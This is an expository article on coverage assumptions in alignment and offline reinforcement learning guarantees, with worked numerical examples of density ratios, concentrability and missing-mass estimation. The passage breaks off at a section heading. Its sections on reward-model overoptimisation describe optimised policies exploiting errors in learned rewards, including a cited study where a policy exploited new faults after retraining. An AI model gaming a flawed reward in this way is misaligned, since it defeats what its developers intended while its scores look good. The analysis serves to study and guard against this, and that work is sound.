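# Coverage assumptions in alignment guarantees, and what happens when the data is thin

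## Guarantees, data and the meaning of coverage

Many theorems about machine learning hold only if the data includes, often enough, the situations and actions on which the conclusion depends. This condition is called a coverage assumption. It matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, because developers often use a limited set of examples to build a stand-in for those wants, then optimise a system to score well on it. A theorem may show that a small error in the stand-in causes only a small loss in performance when the system is used, but whether the theorem applies to a given system depends on which situations and actions the examples cover.

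### The basic terms

The theory comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a program can use rewards to learn how to act. A *state* is the situation the program faces when it makes a decision, and an *action* is one of the options available to it. In a medical example from *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), the state is a patient's condition and the action is the choice of medication.

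*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a smaller, numerical example. A machine is either good or worn, and each period its owner keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a good machine earns a reward of 1, and the machine has an even chance of being worn by the next period. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2, and it stays worn. Replacing a worn machine with a good one costs 0.5.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Keep a good machine, replace a worn one" is a policy. So is a cautious maintenance crew's habit of replacing nine machines in ten, whatever their condition.

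The *return* of a policy is its expected total reward after *discounting*, which gives later rewards less weight. At a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward now counts in full, a reward next period counts for 0.9 of its value, a reward the period after for 0.81, and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which here is 10. If the machine starts out good, the policy of replacing only worn machines has a return of 5.34, the highest possible, while never replacing has a return of 3.45. The difference, 1.89, is the *regret* of never replacing, which is the true reward lost by following that policy instead of the best one.

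An *occupancy measure* is a table of how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted in the same way as rewards and the entries scaled to add up to 1. The best policy spends 69% of its discounted time keeping a good machine and 31% replacing a worn one. A policy's return is 10 times the sum of each pair's reward multiplied by its occupancy. Here that is 10 × (0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 0.5), which matches the 5.34 above, up to rounding.

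The machine's owner knows the reward, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models collect human judgments and fit a *reward model*, a learned function that stands in for the true reward. Given a question about a rash and a candidate reply, the reward model returns a number meant to track how good the reply is. The question is the state and the whole reply is the action. There is only one decision, so the occupancy measure is the probability of each reply.

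### From error on the data to loss in use

The usual guarantee is that if the learned function has a small error on the data, the policy optimised against it has a small regret. The guarantee often includes a sample size. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys results under which, with high probability, a learned policy comes within a chosen distance of the best one after a stated number of episodes. He interprets nearly all of these episode counts as products of factors that include coverage and the complexity of the problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model's error as the average squared gap between learned and true reward over replies from the reference policy, which is the model before optimisation.

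Error on the data and loss in use are averages over different distributions. The link between them takes two lines of algebra. Write p for the data distribution (how often each state-action pair appears in the data), d for a policy's occupancy measure, and e for the size of the learned reward's error on each pair. Summing over all pairs,

Σ d·e = Σ (d/p)·p·e ≤ C · Σ p·e

where d/p is the density ratio and C is its largest value. The equality multiplies and divides by p, which makes sense only where p is above zero. The inequality replaces every ratio by the largest one. So the average error under a policy is at most the largest density ratio times the average error under the data. Theorists call largest ratios of this sort concentrability coefficients.

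Suppose the only records of the machine come from the cautious crew. Replacing good machines, which the best policy never does, makes up 86% of the crew's log. The best policy uses two state-action pairs, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives their density ratios as 7.24 and 7.32. An average reward error of 0.01 in the log could therefore become an average error of 0.073 under the best policy. Discounting multiplies this by 10, so the error in the policy's return could be 0.73.

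Regret needs one more step. Let "best" be the policy with the highest true return and "chosen" the policy with the highest learned return. The regret, true(best) − true(chosen), equals

[true(best) − learned(best)] + [learned(best) − learned(chosen)] + [learned(chosen) − true(chosen)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because the chosen policy has the highest learned return. The outer brackets are the learned reward's average errors, one over the best policy's behavior and the other over the chosen policy's. Applying the inequality to each outer bracket bounds the regret by (C for best + C for chosen) times the average error on the data, with a further factor of 1/(1 − γ) if there is discounting.

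The ratio for the chosen policy is the main source of difficulty. The optimiser selects that policy after the data is collected, and selects it for its high learned reward, which may be an overestimate. A guarantee made in advance has to hold for every policy the optimiser might return, unless the method penalises options with little data (pessimism). This is the reason for requiring full coverage, which means that the data distribution gives positive probability to every state and action that any policy could reach.

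The inequality is tight, since the two sides are equal when all the error is on the pair with the highest density ratio. An error of size e on a pair with data probability p adds only p times e to the average, so a large error on a rare pair can go unnoticed.

### One decision with three actions

For example, a single decision might have three possible actions, A, B and C, with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the learned reward is exactly right for A and B and badly wrong for C.

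| Action | Share of data | True reward | Learned reward | Error | Share × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.099 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |

The average error is 0.0009, less than a thousandth of the reward scale. Optimisation still picks C because it has the highest learned reward. C's true reward is 0.1, while B's is 0.8, so the loss is 0.7, nearly 800 times the average error.

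The inequality accounts for this. A policy that always picks C has a density ratio of 1/0.001, or 1,000, and 1,000 times 0.0009 is 0.9, exactly the error on C. The terms in the three-bracket sum are 0 (the learned reward is right about B), −0.2 (C's learned reward is 0.2 above B's) and 0.9 (the error on C). They add up to the regret of 0.7.

C can win only if its learned reward at least equals B's. The smallest average error that allows this comes from overestimating C's reward as 0.8 instead of 0.1. That is an error of 0.7 on a thousandth of the data, which adds 0.0007 to the average. Each unit of error in B's reward would add 99 times as much to the average as a unit of error in C's. Any average error below 0.0007 therefore rules C out, but 0.0009 is too large to do so.

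Mistakenly preferring A to B would lose only 0.2, but the average error would have to reach 0.0198 (0.099 times 0.2), 28 times the threshold for C, before this mistake became possible. A limit on the average error therefore rules out the mild mistake more easily than the serious one, purely because of how often each action appears. A developer who does not know the true rewards cannot compute either threshold.

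### Thin coverage, no coverage and extrapolation

In the example, C is rare but present, so its density ratio is large but finite. The guarantee therefore still holds in a weaker form, and more data strengthens it. A sample of a thousand records has about a 37% chance of containing no instance of C, but a sample of ten thousand will contain ten on average, which is enough to show that 1.0 is wrong.

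No method can make up for the lack of that data. Suppose the learned reward is 0.5 for actions A, B and C, while the true reward is 0.5 for A and B but either 0 or 1 for C. The average error is 0.0005 either way. A method that picks C with probability q loses 0.5 × (1 − q) if C is worth 1 and 0.5 × q if C is worth 0, so in one of the two cases it loses at least 0.25. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that for any method of choosing replies, there are rewards on which the regret is at least a quarter of the square root of the product of coverage and mean squared error. Coverage here means the density ratio averaged over the replies of a good comparison policy.

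When there are infinitely many possible replies, the density ratio can be finite for every reply and still have no upper limit. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this thin overlap, as distinct from strong overlap, where the ratio has a limit. Without a limit, the inequality above gives no bound, but a squared version that uses the averaged ratio still can. The square of a policy's average error is at most the policy's average density ratio times the mean squared error on the data. For the policy that always picks C, this bound is 1,000 × 0.00081 = 0.81, the square of 0.9.

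Coverage is often thin when the data consists of sequences. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and the logged behaviour takes the right action half the time at each. Coverage looks excellent at each step, but only about one logged sequence in a million gets all twenty right. A language model's reply is also a sequence, built one word or word-piece at a time, so the ratio between the probabilities that two models assign to a whole reply can be enormous even when the models are fairly similar.

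If C is removed from the data altogether, its density ratio becomes 1/0 and the guarantee no longer holds. Every learned reward for C fits the data equally well, and more records from the same source will not help. A plan with several steps loses its guarantee if even one step is missing from the data. For example, if the data never contains the seventh step of a ten-step plan, no reweighting of the logged sequences can recover what the plan would earn.

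Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, analysed the effect of actions missing from the log in one-step decisions such as recommending a film. A standard method estimates a new policy's reward by multiplying each logged reward by its density ratio and averaging. This in effect gives actions absent from the log a reward of zero, which is the highest possible reward when rewards range from −1 to 0. Their example has a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If the bad policy chooses unlogged actions worth −1 60% of the time, the estimate omits their contribution of −0.6 and comes to −0.1, the same as the good policy's value, even with infinite data. They also prove that, for some rewards, the loss is at least the full reward range times the largest share of choices that any candidate policy gives to unlogged actions.

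When the data lacks support for some of a policy's choices, we can only place the policy's true reward within a range. With C gone from the data, a policy that picks B 70% of the time and C 30% has a true reward between 0.56 and 0.86, given only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The width of the range, 0.3, equals the share of choices the data doesn't cover.

In practice people seldom stop at the range, because reward models score new replies by their resemblance to old ones, and often do so well. A claim about uncovered cases then depends on both the data and an assumption about how rewards behave in those cases. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) describes accurate extrapolation by a fitted model as a "strong and unverifiable assumption". It instead proposes a weaker assumption, that the true average outcome changes by no more than a fixed amount per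 unit of distance between cases.

The three actions show both the gain and the risk. Suppose A, B and C lie on a line, 0.1 apart, and we assume that rewards change by at most 2 per unit of distance. C's reward must then lie within 0.2 of B's, between 0.6 and 1.0, which is a much narrower range than 0 to 1. But C's true reward is 0.1, so the assumption is false, even though the records of A and B are fully consistent with it.

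If we make the stronger assumption that reward is exactly linear in two features of a reply, such as length and politeness, then records that vary both features independently determine the reward of every reply, logged or not. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, explains that this kind of coverage is enough for ordinary prediction when the model has the right form, but not for decisions over many steps, where a learner bases its estimates on its own earlier ones and the errors compound. Some of these problems can't be solved with any practical amount of data.

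### Why test accuracy does not settle the matter

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines as agreement with the true reward in ranking pairs of outputs. In the three-action example, the learned reward correctly ranks 98.9% of pairs of different actions drawn from the data, but optimising it loses 0.7. A second reward model that swaps the scores of A and B but scores C correctly has an accuracy of 1.1% and an average error over 200 times larger than the first model's. Optimising it picks A and loses only 0.2.

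The numbers are contrived, but the reason behind them applies generally. A test set from the same source as the training data has the same gaps, but optimisation changes which outputs occur. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that good prediction under the distribution of the preference data does not guarantee good behaviour under the distribution that the optimised policy produces.

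How much this matters depends on how hard one optimises. Best-of-N sampling draws N replies from the reference policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It cannot make any reply more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so its density ratio is at most N. In the example, the expected learned reward keeps rising with N. The expected true reward rises from 0.62 with one draw to 0.77 at around 33 draws, as B turns up more often, then falls to 0.36 at a thousand draws because C has usually appeared by then.

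In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well benchmark accuracy predicts results in use. Across 113 reward models, accuracy correlated at 0.87 with performance under best-of-16 sampling, perhaps partly because this method caps the density ratio at 16. They then trained language models against 17 of the reward models with proximal policy optimisation, which changes the model's own probabilities and has no such cap. Very low benchmark scores still predicted poor results to some extent, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts than those used to train the policy. The prompt mismatch is clearly a coverage problem, but the base model mismatch had the larger effect and is less obviously explained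 by coverage.

Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training, and other results are consistent with this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and similarly accurate reward models led to different outcomes. *R-Align* (2026) also reports that accuracy on labels was a weak predictor, and that a score that took account of the reward model's stated reasons was a much better one.

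An obvious remedy is to measure accuracy on the optimised policy's own outputs and retrain on the errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tests the retraining step. The researchers trained a new reward model on outputs from a run in which the policy had exploited the old one, targeting the specific faults they had found. The two reward models had similar average accuracy on the test set. When the researchers optimised a policy against the new model, the separate quality measure again rose and then fell while the model's scores kept climbing, and the policy exploited mostly different faults.

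## How to find a coverage assumption and measure it

Test accuracy cannot show whether a guarantee applies to an optimised policy, so a reader has to work out from the theorem what it requires of the data. This requirement is not always called "coverage". It may be a numbered assumption, a phrase in a definition or a constant in the final bound, and sometimes it appears only in the proof.

### Reading a theorem

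The first step is to identify which policies the theorem's conclusion is about. A bound on regret involves both the best policy and the policy the method returns, while a bound on the error of an estimated return involves only the policy under evaluation. The next step is to find the distribution over which the theorem measures the learner's error, which is usually the data distribution. If the policy and the data visit different state-action pairs, some line of the proof has to turn error on the data into error under the policy, and the coverage assumption is whatever makes that line true.

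Then trace every symbol in the bound to its definition, and look for clauses like these:

| Form | How the clause typically reads | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite visits | The learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often. | Endless data that leaves no pair out |
| Positive action probability | The logging policy gives positive probability to every action the new policy might take. | Some randomness in each logged state |
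| Reachability | The process can get from any state to any other. | An environment without dead ends, and a data collector who explores it |
| Full-support weighting | Let D be a distribution with positive weight on every state-action pair. | At least a trace of everything |
| Bounded ratio | For some finite C, no policy has a density ratio above C. | Plenty of whatever any policy could do often |
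| Free queries | The learner may sample the outcome of any state-action pair on request. | A simulator, or an environment that people can reset at will |
| Worst-case norm | The learned function is within ε of the true one at every pair. | Accuracy even where there is no data |
| Unnamed constant | The error is at most a constant divided by √n, for n records. | Whatever went into the constant |
| Smallest probability | The number of records needed is proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest pair. | No pair much rarer than the rest |

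Guarantees that assume infinite visits or leave constants unnamed hide the most about how much data they require. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, warn that a result about infinite data can hide how quickly the data requirement grows. One of their bounds contains a per-step ratio raised to the power of the number of steps. With a ratio of 2 and 30 steps, that factor is about a billion. An author who treats it as a constant can still truthfully write that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

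Positive action probability doesn't guarantee that the data covers every state. If a clinic randomises treatment for every adult it sees, the clause holds for adults, but the records contain nothing about children. The clause gives coverage only if the new policy will start from the same situations as the old one, and even then a long sequence of choices may have a tiny probability. Reachability is weaker still, because it describes the environment rather than the data. In Go, as Che observes, some policy can reach almost any state-action pair. Data spread evenly over all of them would formally satisfy an all-policy assumption, but the density ratio would depend on the enormous number of states.

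A full-support weighting may give some pair a weight of one in a billion. The full-support assumption is common where the analyst chooses the weights, as in measures of distance between reward functions. Free queries, which Steier lists as "generative model", suit a simulator much better than a hospital.

The worst-case norm is easy to miss because its definition includes no data distribution. Jiang and Xie contrast their own result with a classical one that uses this norm to bound the largest error in a function by the largest inconsistency in it. They point out that fitting a function to data controls only an average. In the three-action example, the average error is 0.0009 and the largest is 0.9.

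### Removing a state from the data

If none of these clauses appears, you can look for the assumption by deleting a state that the policy uses and going through the proof line by line. A short proof from Jiang and Xie about estimating a policy's return with a *value function* shows how this works. A value function gives the expected discounted total reward from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards.

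For the true value function, the value of a state-action pair equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value at the next step. A candidate function may not satisfy this equation, and the difference between the two sides at each pair is its *Bellman residual*.

If the machine from the previous section is replaced only when worn, a good machine is worth 5.34 and a worn one 4.31. Suppose a candidate function assigns 6 to a good machine and 4.31 to a worn one. Its residuals can be calculated without knowing the true values. For keeping a good machine, the reward plus the discounted next value is 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4.31) = 5.64, so the residual is 6 − 5.64 = 0.36. For replacing a worn one, it is −0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.9, so the residual is 4.31 − 4.9 = −0.59.

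The proof has four steps:

1. The error in the estimated return equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average residual under the policy's occupancy measure. Here that is 10 × (0.69 × 0.36 − 0.31 × 0.59) = 0.66, which matches 6 − 5.34.
2. The size of the average residual is at most the square root of the mean squared residual, still under the policy.
3. The mean squared residual under the policy is at most the largest density ratio times the mean squared residual under the data.
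4. With enough records and a suitable set of candidate functions, the method finds a candidate whose mean squared residual under the data is small.

Now suppose the log stops as soon as a machine becomes worn. It contains owners' decisions to keep good machines and the condition of each machine one period later, but no decisions about worn machines. A candidate that values both conditions at 10 has no residual on this log, because 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10. A candidate that values a worn machine at 0 and a good one at 1.82 also has no residual. The true value of a good machine is 5.34.

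Steps 1, 2 and 4 still hold. For the candidate with both values at 10, the residual for replacing a worn machine is 10 − (−0.5 + 9) = 1.5, and 10 × 0.31 × 1.5 equals the whole error in the return, up to rounding. Step 3 fails because the policy spends 31% of its time replacing worn machines and the data contains no examples of this, which makes the density ratio 0.31/0. Jiang and Xie treat such a ratio as infinite, so the inequality gives no finite bound.

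Sometimes no step breaks, because either the conclusion does not depend on the deleted state or another assumption makes up for the missing data. A common assumption of this kind is that rewards or values can be computed from known features with a simple formula.

### Concentrability and its weaker versions

Step 3 requires a number, which theorists define in several ways. The most demanding definition is *all-policy concentrability*, the largest density ratio over all policies and state-action pairs. *Single-policy concentrability* is the largest density ratio for one chosen policy, usually the optimal one.

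In the three-action example, all-policy concentrability is 1,000, the ratio for always picking C. The best policy always picks B, so its single-policy concentrability is 1/0.099, or about 10.1. The error bounds in Jiang and Xie grow with the square root of the ratio of this coefficient to the number of records. Other things being equal, a method that needs coverage of every policy requires about 99 times as many records for the same bound as a method that needs coverage of only the best policy. For the smaller coefficient to apply, the method has to be pessimistic about options with little data.

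For the maintenance crew's log, the optimal policy's coefficient is 7.32. The all-policy coefficient is about 174. It comes from the policy of never replacing the machine, which spends 82% of its discounted time keeping a worn machine, a state-action pair that makes up only 0.47% of the log. A bound with the smallest probability in the denominator would use 1/0.0047, or about 212. This measure is the strictest of the three because it doesn't account for the fact that no policy starting with a good machine can spend all its time on a worn one. With a million state-action pairs, it would be at least a million.

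The largest ratio can also overstate how poorly the data covers the policy, because it counts a pair fully even if the policy hardly ever visits it. The averaged version weights each ratio by how often the policy visits the pair. Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023), in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the square root of this average L2 concentrability. In their two-action example, the rare action makes up ε² of the data and the policy picks it with probability ε. If ε is 0.001, the policy's largest ratio is 1,000 but its averaged ratio is just under 2.

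Dividing the number of records by the averaged ratio gives roughly the *effective sample size*, the number of records drawn from the policy itself that would be equally informative. For the three actions:

| Policy | Largest ratio | Averaged ratio | Effective size of 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.1 | 1.1 | 9,000 |
| Always B (the best) | 10.1 | 10.1 | 990 |
| B 90% of the time, C 10% | 100 | 18.2 | 550 |
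| Always C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

The averaged ratio cannot exceed the largest ratio. Some papers report the averaged ratio and others report its square root, so a coefficient of 3.2 in one paper may mean the same as 10.1 in another.

### Coverage that depends on the model

The density ratio ignores what kind of errors the learner can make, but a version based on Bellman residuals accounts for them. For each candidate value function, it divides the mean squared residual under the policy by the mean squared residual under the data, then takes the largest result. A gap in the data does no harm if every candidate that is wrong in that region is also wrong where there is data.

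This measure is never larger than the largest density ratio, but its advantage disappears as the set of candidates becomes richer. The two are equal if some candidate can put all its residual on the pair with the highest density ratio. Zhu and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on the measure with very flexible function classes. Neither this measure nor the averaged ratio is always the weaker assumption. With a very flexible class, this measure can exceed the averaged ratio, while with a narrow class it can be finite even when both density-ratio measures are infinite.

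*Feature coverage* applies the same idea when the value is a weighted sum of features that describe each state-action pair. The data has to vary enough in every direction of feature space to determine the weights. This can be checked by multiplying each record's features together in pairs, averaging the products over the data and arranging the averages in a matrix, which theorists call a covariance matrix. Che defines feature coverage as a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix, which measures how much information the data holds in the direction it covers least. If that eigenvalue is zero, the data leaves some combination of weights undetermined.

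Actions A, B and C are again on a line, at positions 0, 1 and 2, and each has the features (1, position). If the log contains 90% A, 10% B and no C, the matrix has rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), and its smallest eigenvalue is 0.089. Because this is above zero, the data has feature coverage even though the density ratio for C is infinite.

A straight line's error at C is twice its error at B minus its error at A. Its squared error at C is therefore at most 4/0.1 + 1/0.9, or about 41, times the mean squared error on the data. In matrix terms, the factor of 41 is the inverse of the covariance matrix multiplied on both sides by C's feature list. A rougher bound uses only the covariance matrix's smallest eigenvalue, 0.089. Dividing the squared length of C's feature list, 5, by this eigenvalue gives 56.

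This guarantee depends on assuming that the rewards lie on a straight line. The line through A's reward of 0.6 and B's reward of 0.8 gives C a reward of 1.0, the mistaken score in the original example. The line has no error on the data, and 41 times zero is zero, so the guarantee would put the error on C at zero when it is actually 0.9.

Jiang and Xie describe an even weaker requirement for cases where only a policy's overall return matters. Suppose the log contains only B. A policy that picks A half the time and C half the time has average features (1, 1), the same as B's. If reward is linear in the features, the policy's return equals B's reward, even though the log contains neither A nor C. The data are still not enough to distinguish A's reward from C's.

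A finite coefficient of any of these kinds is not enough without the right additional assumptions. Che's table of known results includes a case where the data covers all policies and the features can express every policy's value function, but no method succeeds with a practical amount of data. That case assumes the records are independent draws. The same two assumptions are enough if the records are whole sequences generated by a policy.

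### Why the ratio explodes for long texts

The density ratio of a whole reply is the product of the ratios at each token (a word or word-piece). If an optimised model makes every token of some reply 10% more likely than the reference policy does, the ratio is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, after 100 tokens and about 5 × 10²⁰ after 500. The ratio stays below 3 over 500 tokens only if the increase per token is about 0.2% or less.

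Long tasks do not always behave this way. Jiang and Xie describe a process with a single state and two actions, where the logged actions are split evenly between the two and the new policy always takes the same one. Over 20 steps, the ratio for the whole sequence is about a million, as in the twenty-step task earlier. The ratio for the state-action pair is only 2, because every step returns to the same state, so a record from any step is useful. A method that estimates values state by state can exploit this.

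In text generation, the state includes everything written so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same state, and the possible texts form a tree. With two options at each of 20 steps, the tree has about a million endings. In any dataset, at least one ending makes up a millionth or less of the records, and some policy always produces that ending. All-policy concentrability is therefore at least a million for every dataset. The lowest value that any dataset could achieve is called coverability.

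Multiplying one increase by itself describes a bad case, since most replies have some ratios above 1 and others below it. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the share of texts with a large ratio instead of the largest ratio. This share is the probability that a text from the data distribution is at least N times as likely under that distribution as under a trained model. The model would probably miss such a text in N attempts.

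The KL divergence, a more familiar measure, is the average logarithm of the same ratio. It limits the share of badly covered texts, but it tends to grow with length. Suppose it is 2 for texts of 100 tokens. By Chen and colleagues' inequality, at most 34% of those texts then have a ratio of 1,000 or more. If the divergence grows in proportion to length, it reaches 6 at 300 tokens, and the limit rises above 100%, which makes it uninformative. Yet when Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence grew in proportion to length while the share of badly covered texts did not. A large total divergence is therefore weak evidence of bad coverage on long texts, although it rules out a guarantee based on the divergence alone.

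### Which coefficients can be estimated

For a single decision with known logging probabilities, anyone can compute the density ratio of any policy. With several decisions, the ratio also depends on how the environment responds, which the learner does not know, so Jiang and Xie call it "generally inaccessible". The optimal policy's ratio is even harder to compute because nobody knows the optimal policy before solving the problem. Some theorems still need a bound on it as an input. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) assumes that the optimal policy's largest ratio is at most C\* and that "such an upper bound C\* is known". A user would have to get that bound from somewhere other than the log.

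The ratio is easier to estimate for a particular candidate policy. Steier recommends training a classifier to distinguish logged state-action pairs from those that the candidate generates in a learned model of the environment. The analyst uses the classifier's probabilities to estimate a density ratio for each record, caps these ratios, and uses them as weights to compute the effective sample size. Steier suggests going ahead only if the effective sample size is at least 200 at every step, 99% of the weights are at most 30, and 95% of the records have a leverage score of at most 0.5. A leverage score measures a record's influence on a fitted formula, and it is high where few other records point in the same direction of feature space.

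In Steier's worked example, a random policy generates 5,000 episodes on a ten-by-ten grid. The candidate policy fails all three tests, with an effective sample size of 74. Adding 200 episodes collected near the candidate's path raises the effective sample size to 312, and the candidate then passes. The thresholds are rules of thumb, and Steier lists reliable confidence intervals for such estimates as an open problem. The learned model of the environment is also least trustworthy where the records are scarce, which is where the test depends on it.

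Effective sample size also fails to detect choices that are absent from the log. Suppose the log contains 90% A and 10% B, and the candidate policy picks A 45% of the time, B 5% and C 50%. Every logged record then has a weight of 0.5, so the effective sample size equals the full number of records, even though half of the candidate's choices are missing from the log. The average weight does show the gap, because with exact ratios it equals the share of the candidate's choices that the data supports, here 0.5 instead of 1. Rescaling the weights to average 1 removes this information.

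Developers can compute the probability of any reply under both the reference language model and the optimised one, so they know the ratio for every reply they sample. They cannot find the largest ratio this way, because they cannot list every possible reply. If people wrote the data, developers cannot compute even the individual ratios, because nobody knows how likely people were to write a given text. Chen and colleagues note that neither the KL divergence nor their own coverage measure can in general be estimated from such data. Both can be estimated if the data comes from a teacher model whose probabilities are available.

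### Estimating the share of unseen cases

The *missing mass* is a useful quantity that needs no density ratio. It is the total probability, under the data distribution, of all the cases that the sample does not contain. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the fraction of elements that appear "exactly once in the sample" (*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, 2023). If 300 of 10,000 logged questions are of a kind that occurs only once, the estimate is 3%.

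The share of records whose case appears only once estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of the cases not in the data. This works because a case seen once would have been new if its record had come last. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) gives a short proof. A case with probability P is absent from n independent draws with probability (1 − P)ⁿ, so it contributes P(1 − P)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. It contributes P(1 − P)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected share of records whose case appears only once. Summed over all cases, the two quantities differ by at most 1/n.

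They also give a margin of error that holds for every distribution. For 10,000 records and 95% confidence, it is about 5 percentage points, so the 3% in the example could be as high as 8%. The typical error is smaller, at most 0.8 points for 10,000 records, because the worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/n according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017).

These are absolute errors, and they can be large compared with the missing mass. If a thousand records contain hundreds of As, dozens of Bs and no C, the estimate is zero, while the true missing mass is 0.001. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator can achieve a small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample. Relative error matters here because an optimiser can end up choosing a one-in-a-thousand action every time.

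The estimate also assumes independent draws. A process might instead pick a state at random, stay there for exactly two steps and then pick again. No state would then appear just once, so the estimate would be zero even if the sample had missed most of the states. *Just Wing It* (2024) confirms that the standard estimate can stay biased on sequential data however many records are added, and offers a corrected version for processes that settle into a stable long-run pattern.

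The estimate also depends on what counts as the same case. Almost every long reply is unique, so the estimate would be close to 100% if whole replies were the cases, but zero if the cases were two broad topics. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) widens the measure to include cases with fewer than a chosen number of records. It reports that about 95% of the probability lies in cases with fewer than five records, both in data from wearable motion sensors and in 275 hospital admissions.

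Those figures depend heavily on how finely the researchers divided the cases. In one public sensor dataset, adding orientation and intensity to the type of activity raised the number of observed states from 14 to 78, and the 95% figure comes from an even finer division. Pal and colleagues also computed their results from raw sample shares, not the Good–Turing formula. Raw shares give unseen cases a probability of zero, so with a threshold of one record the result would always be no blind spots. The measure is reasonable for comparing datasets under a fixed set of categories, but the 95% figure does not describe machine learning data in general.

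Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. Bubeck and colleagues consider several sources of samples and keep a separate missing mass for each, because the same unseen items can be rare in one source and common in another. An optimised policy is a new source, so it has its own missing mass. If C is absent from the log, the missing mass is 0.001 under the data distribution and 1 under a policy that always picks C.

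For single decisions, coverage can be checked directly by drawing a fresh sample from the optimised policy and counting the outputs that belong to cases missing from the log. If there are none in 1,000 independent draws, the unseen share under that policy is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This check doesn't require true rewards, but its result is out of date once the policy is optimised further. In a task with many steps, the check requires running the policy or trusting a simulator, and people often use logged data to avoid such trials.

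### A checklist for coverage claims

1. Write down the conclusion and the policies it describes. Include the policy that the optimiser will return, if the conclusion depends on it.
2. Write down the distribution over which the theorem measures error, and how the data arose: independent draws, whole sequences or free queries.
3. Find the line of the proof that turns error on the data into error under the policy. Expand every constant in it.
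4. Delete a state or action that the policy uses. If every line still holds, name the assumption that fills the gap.
5. Name the coefficient. Does it range over all policies or one, take the largest ratio or an average, and depend on features or a set of candidate functions?
6. Decide what counts as one case, and whether the ratio applies to single decisions or to whole sequences.
7. Compute the coefficient if the probabilities are known. Otherwise estimate it for the candidate policy, and check that the weights average close to 1 before rescaling.
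8. Measure the unseen share on the policy's own outputs, and repeat the measurement after each round of optimisation.
9. Label the coefficient as computed, estimated, assumed or infinite. If it is assumed, state what evidence outside the data supports it.

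## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from a fixed log of past decisions and cannot try anything new. Hospitals and makers of self-driving cars have good reason to want this, since testing a half-trained policy on patients or in traffic could kill someone. The drawback, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, is that the analyst cannot change how the logged actions were chosen.

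### Fitted Q-iteration

A standard method is *fitted Q-iteration*, which Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, analyse in a simplified setting. It looks for the optimal value function, which gives the expected discounted reward from taking an action in a state and acting as well as possible afterwards. The user supplies the log and a set of candidate functions, such as everything a neural network of a certain size can represent. The procedure is:

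1. Start with any candidate, for example one that is zero everywhere.
2. For each record, compute a target. This is the logged reward plus γ times the highest value that the current candidate gives to any action in the next state.
3. Find the candidate with the smallest average squared distance from the targets, and make it the current one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The learned policy picks the highest-valued action in each state.

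For the machine that is either good or worn, with plenty of records of every state-action pair and a candidate set that includes every possible table of values, the rounds go as follows (replacing a machine costs 0.5 whatever its condition):

| Round | Keep good | Replace good | Keep worn | Replace worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
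| 3 | 1.87 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Limit | 5.34 | 4.31 | 4.08 | 4.31 |

After one round, keeping a worn machine looks better than replacing it, because the calculation covers only one period ahead. From the second round on, replacing it looks better, which is correct.

Now suppose the log contains no record of anyone keeping a worn machine, and the starting candidate happens to value that choice at 8. No target ever corrects this value. Because step 2 takes the highest value in the next state, the error spreads to pairs that the log covers well. The value of a good machine settles at 8.36 instead of 5.34, and replacing a worn machine appears to be worth 7.03. Since that is less than 8, the learned policy never replaces a machine, and its true return is 3.45.

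### Where the error bound uses all-policy concentrability

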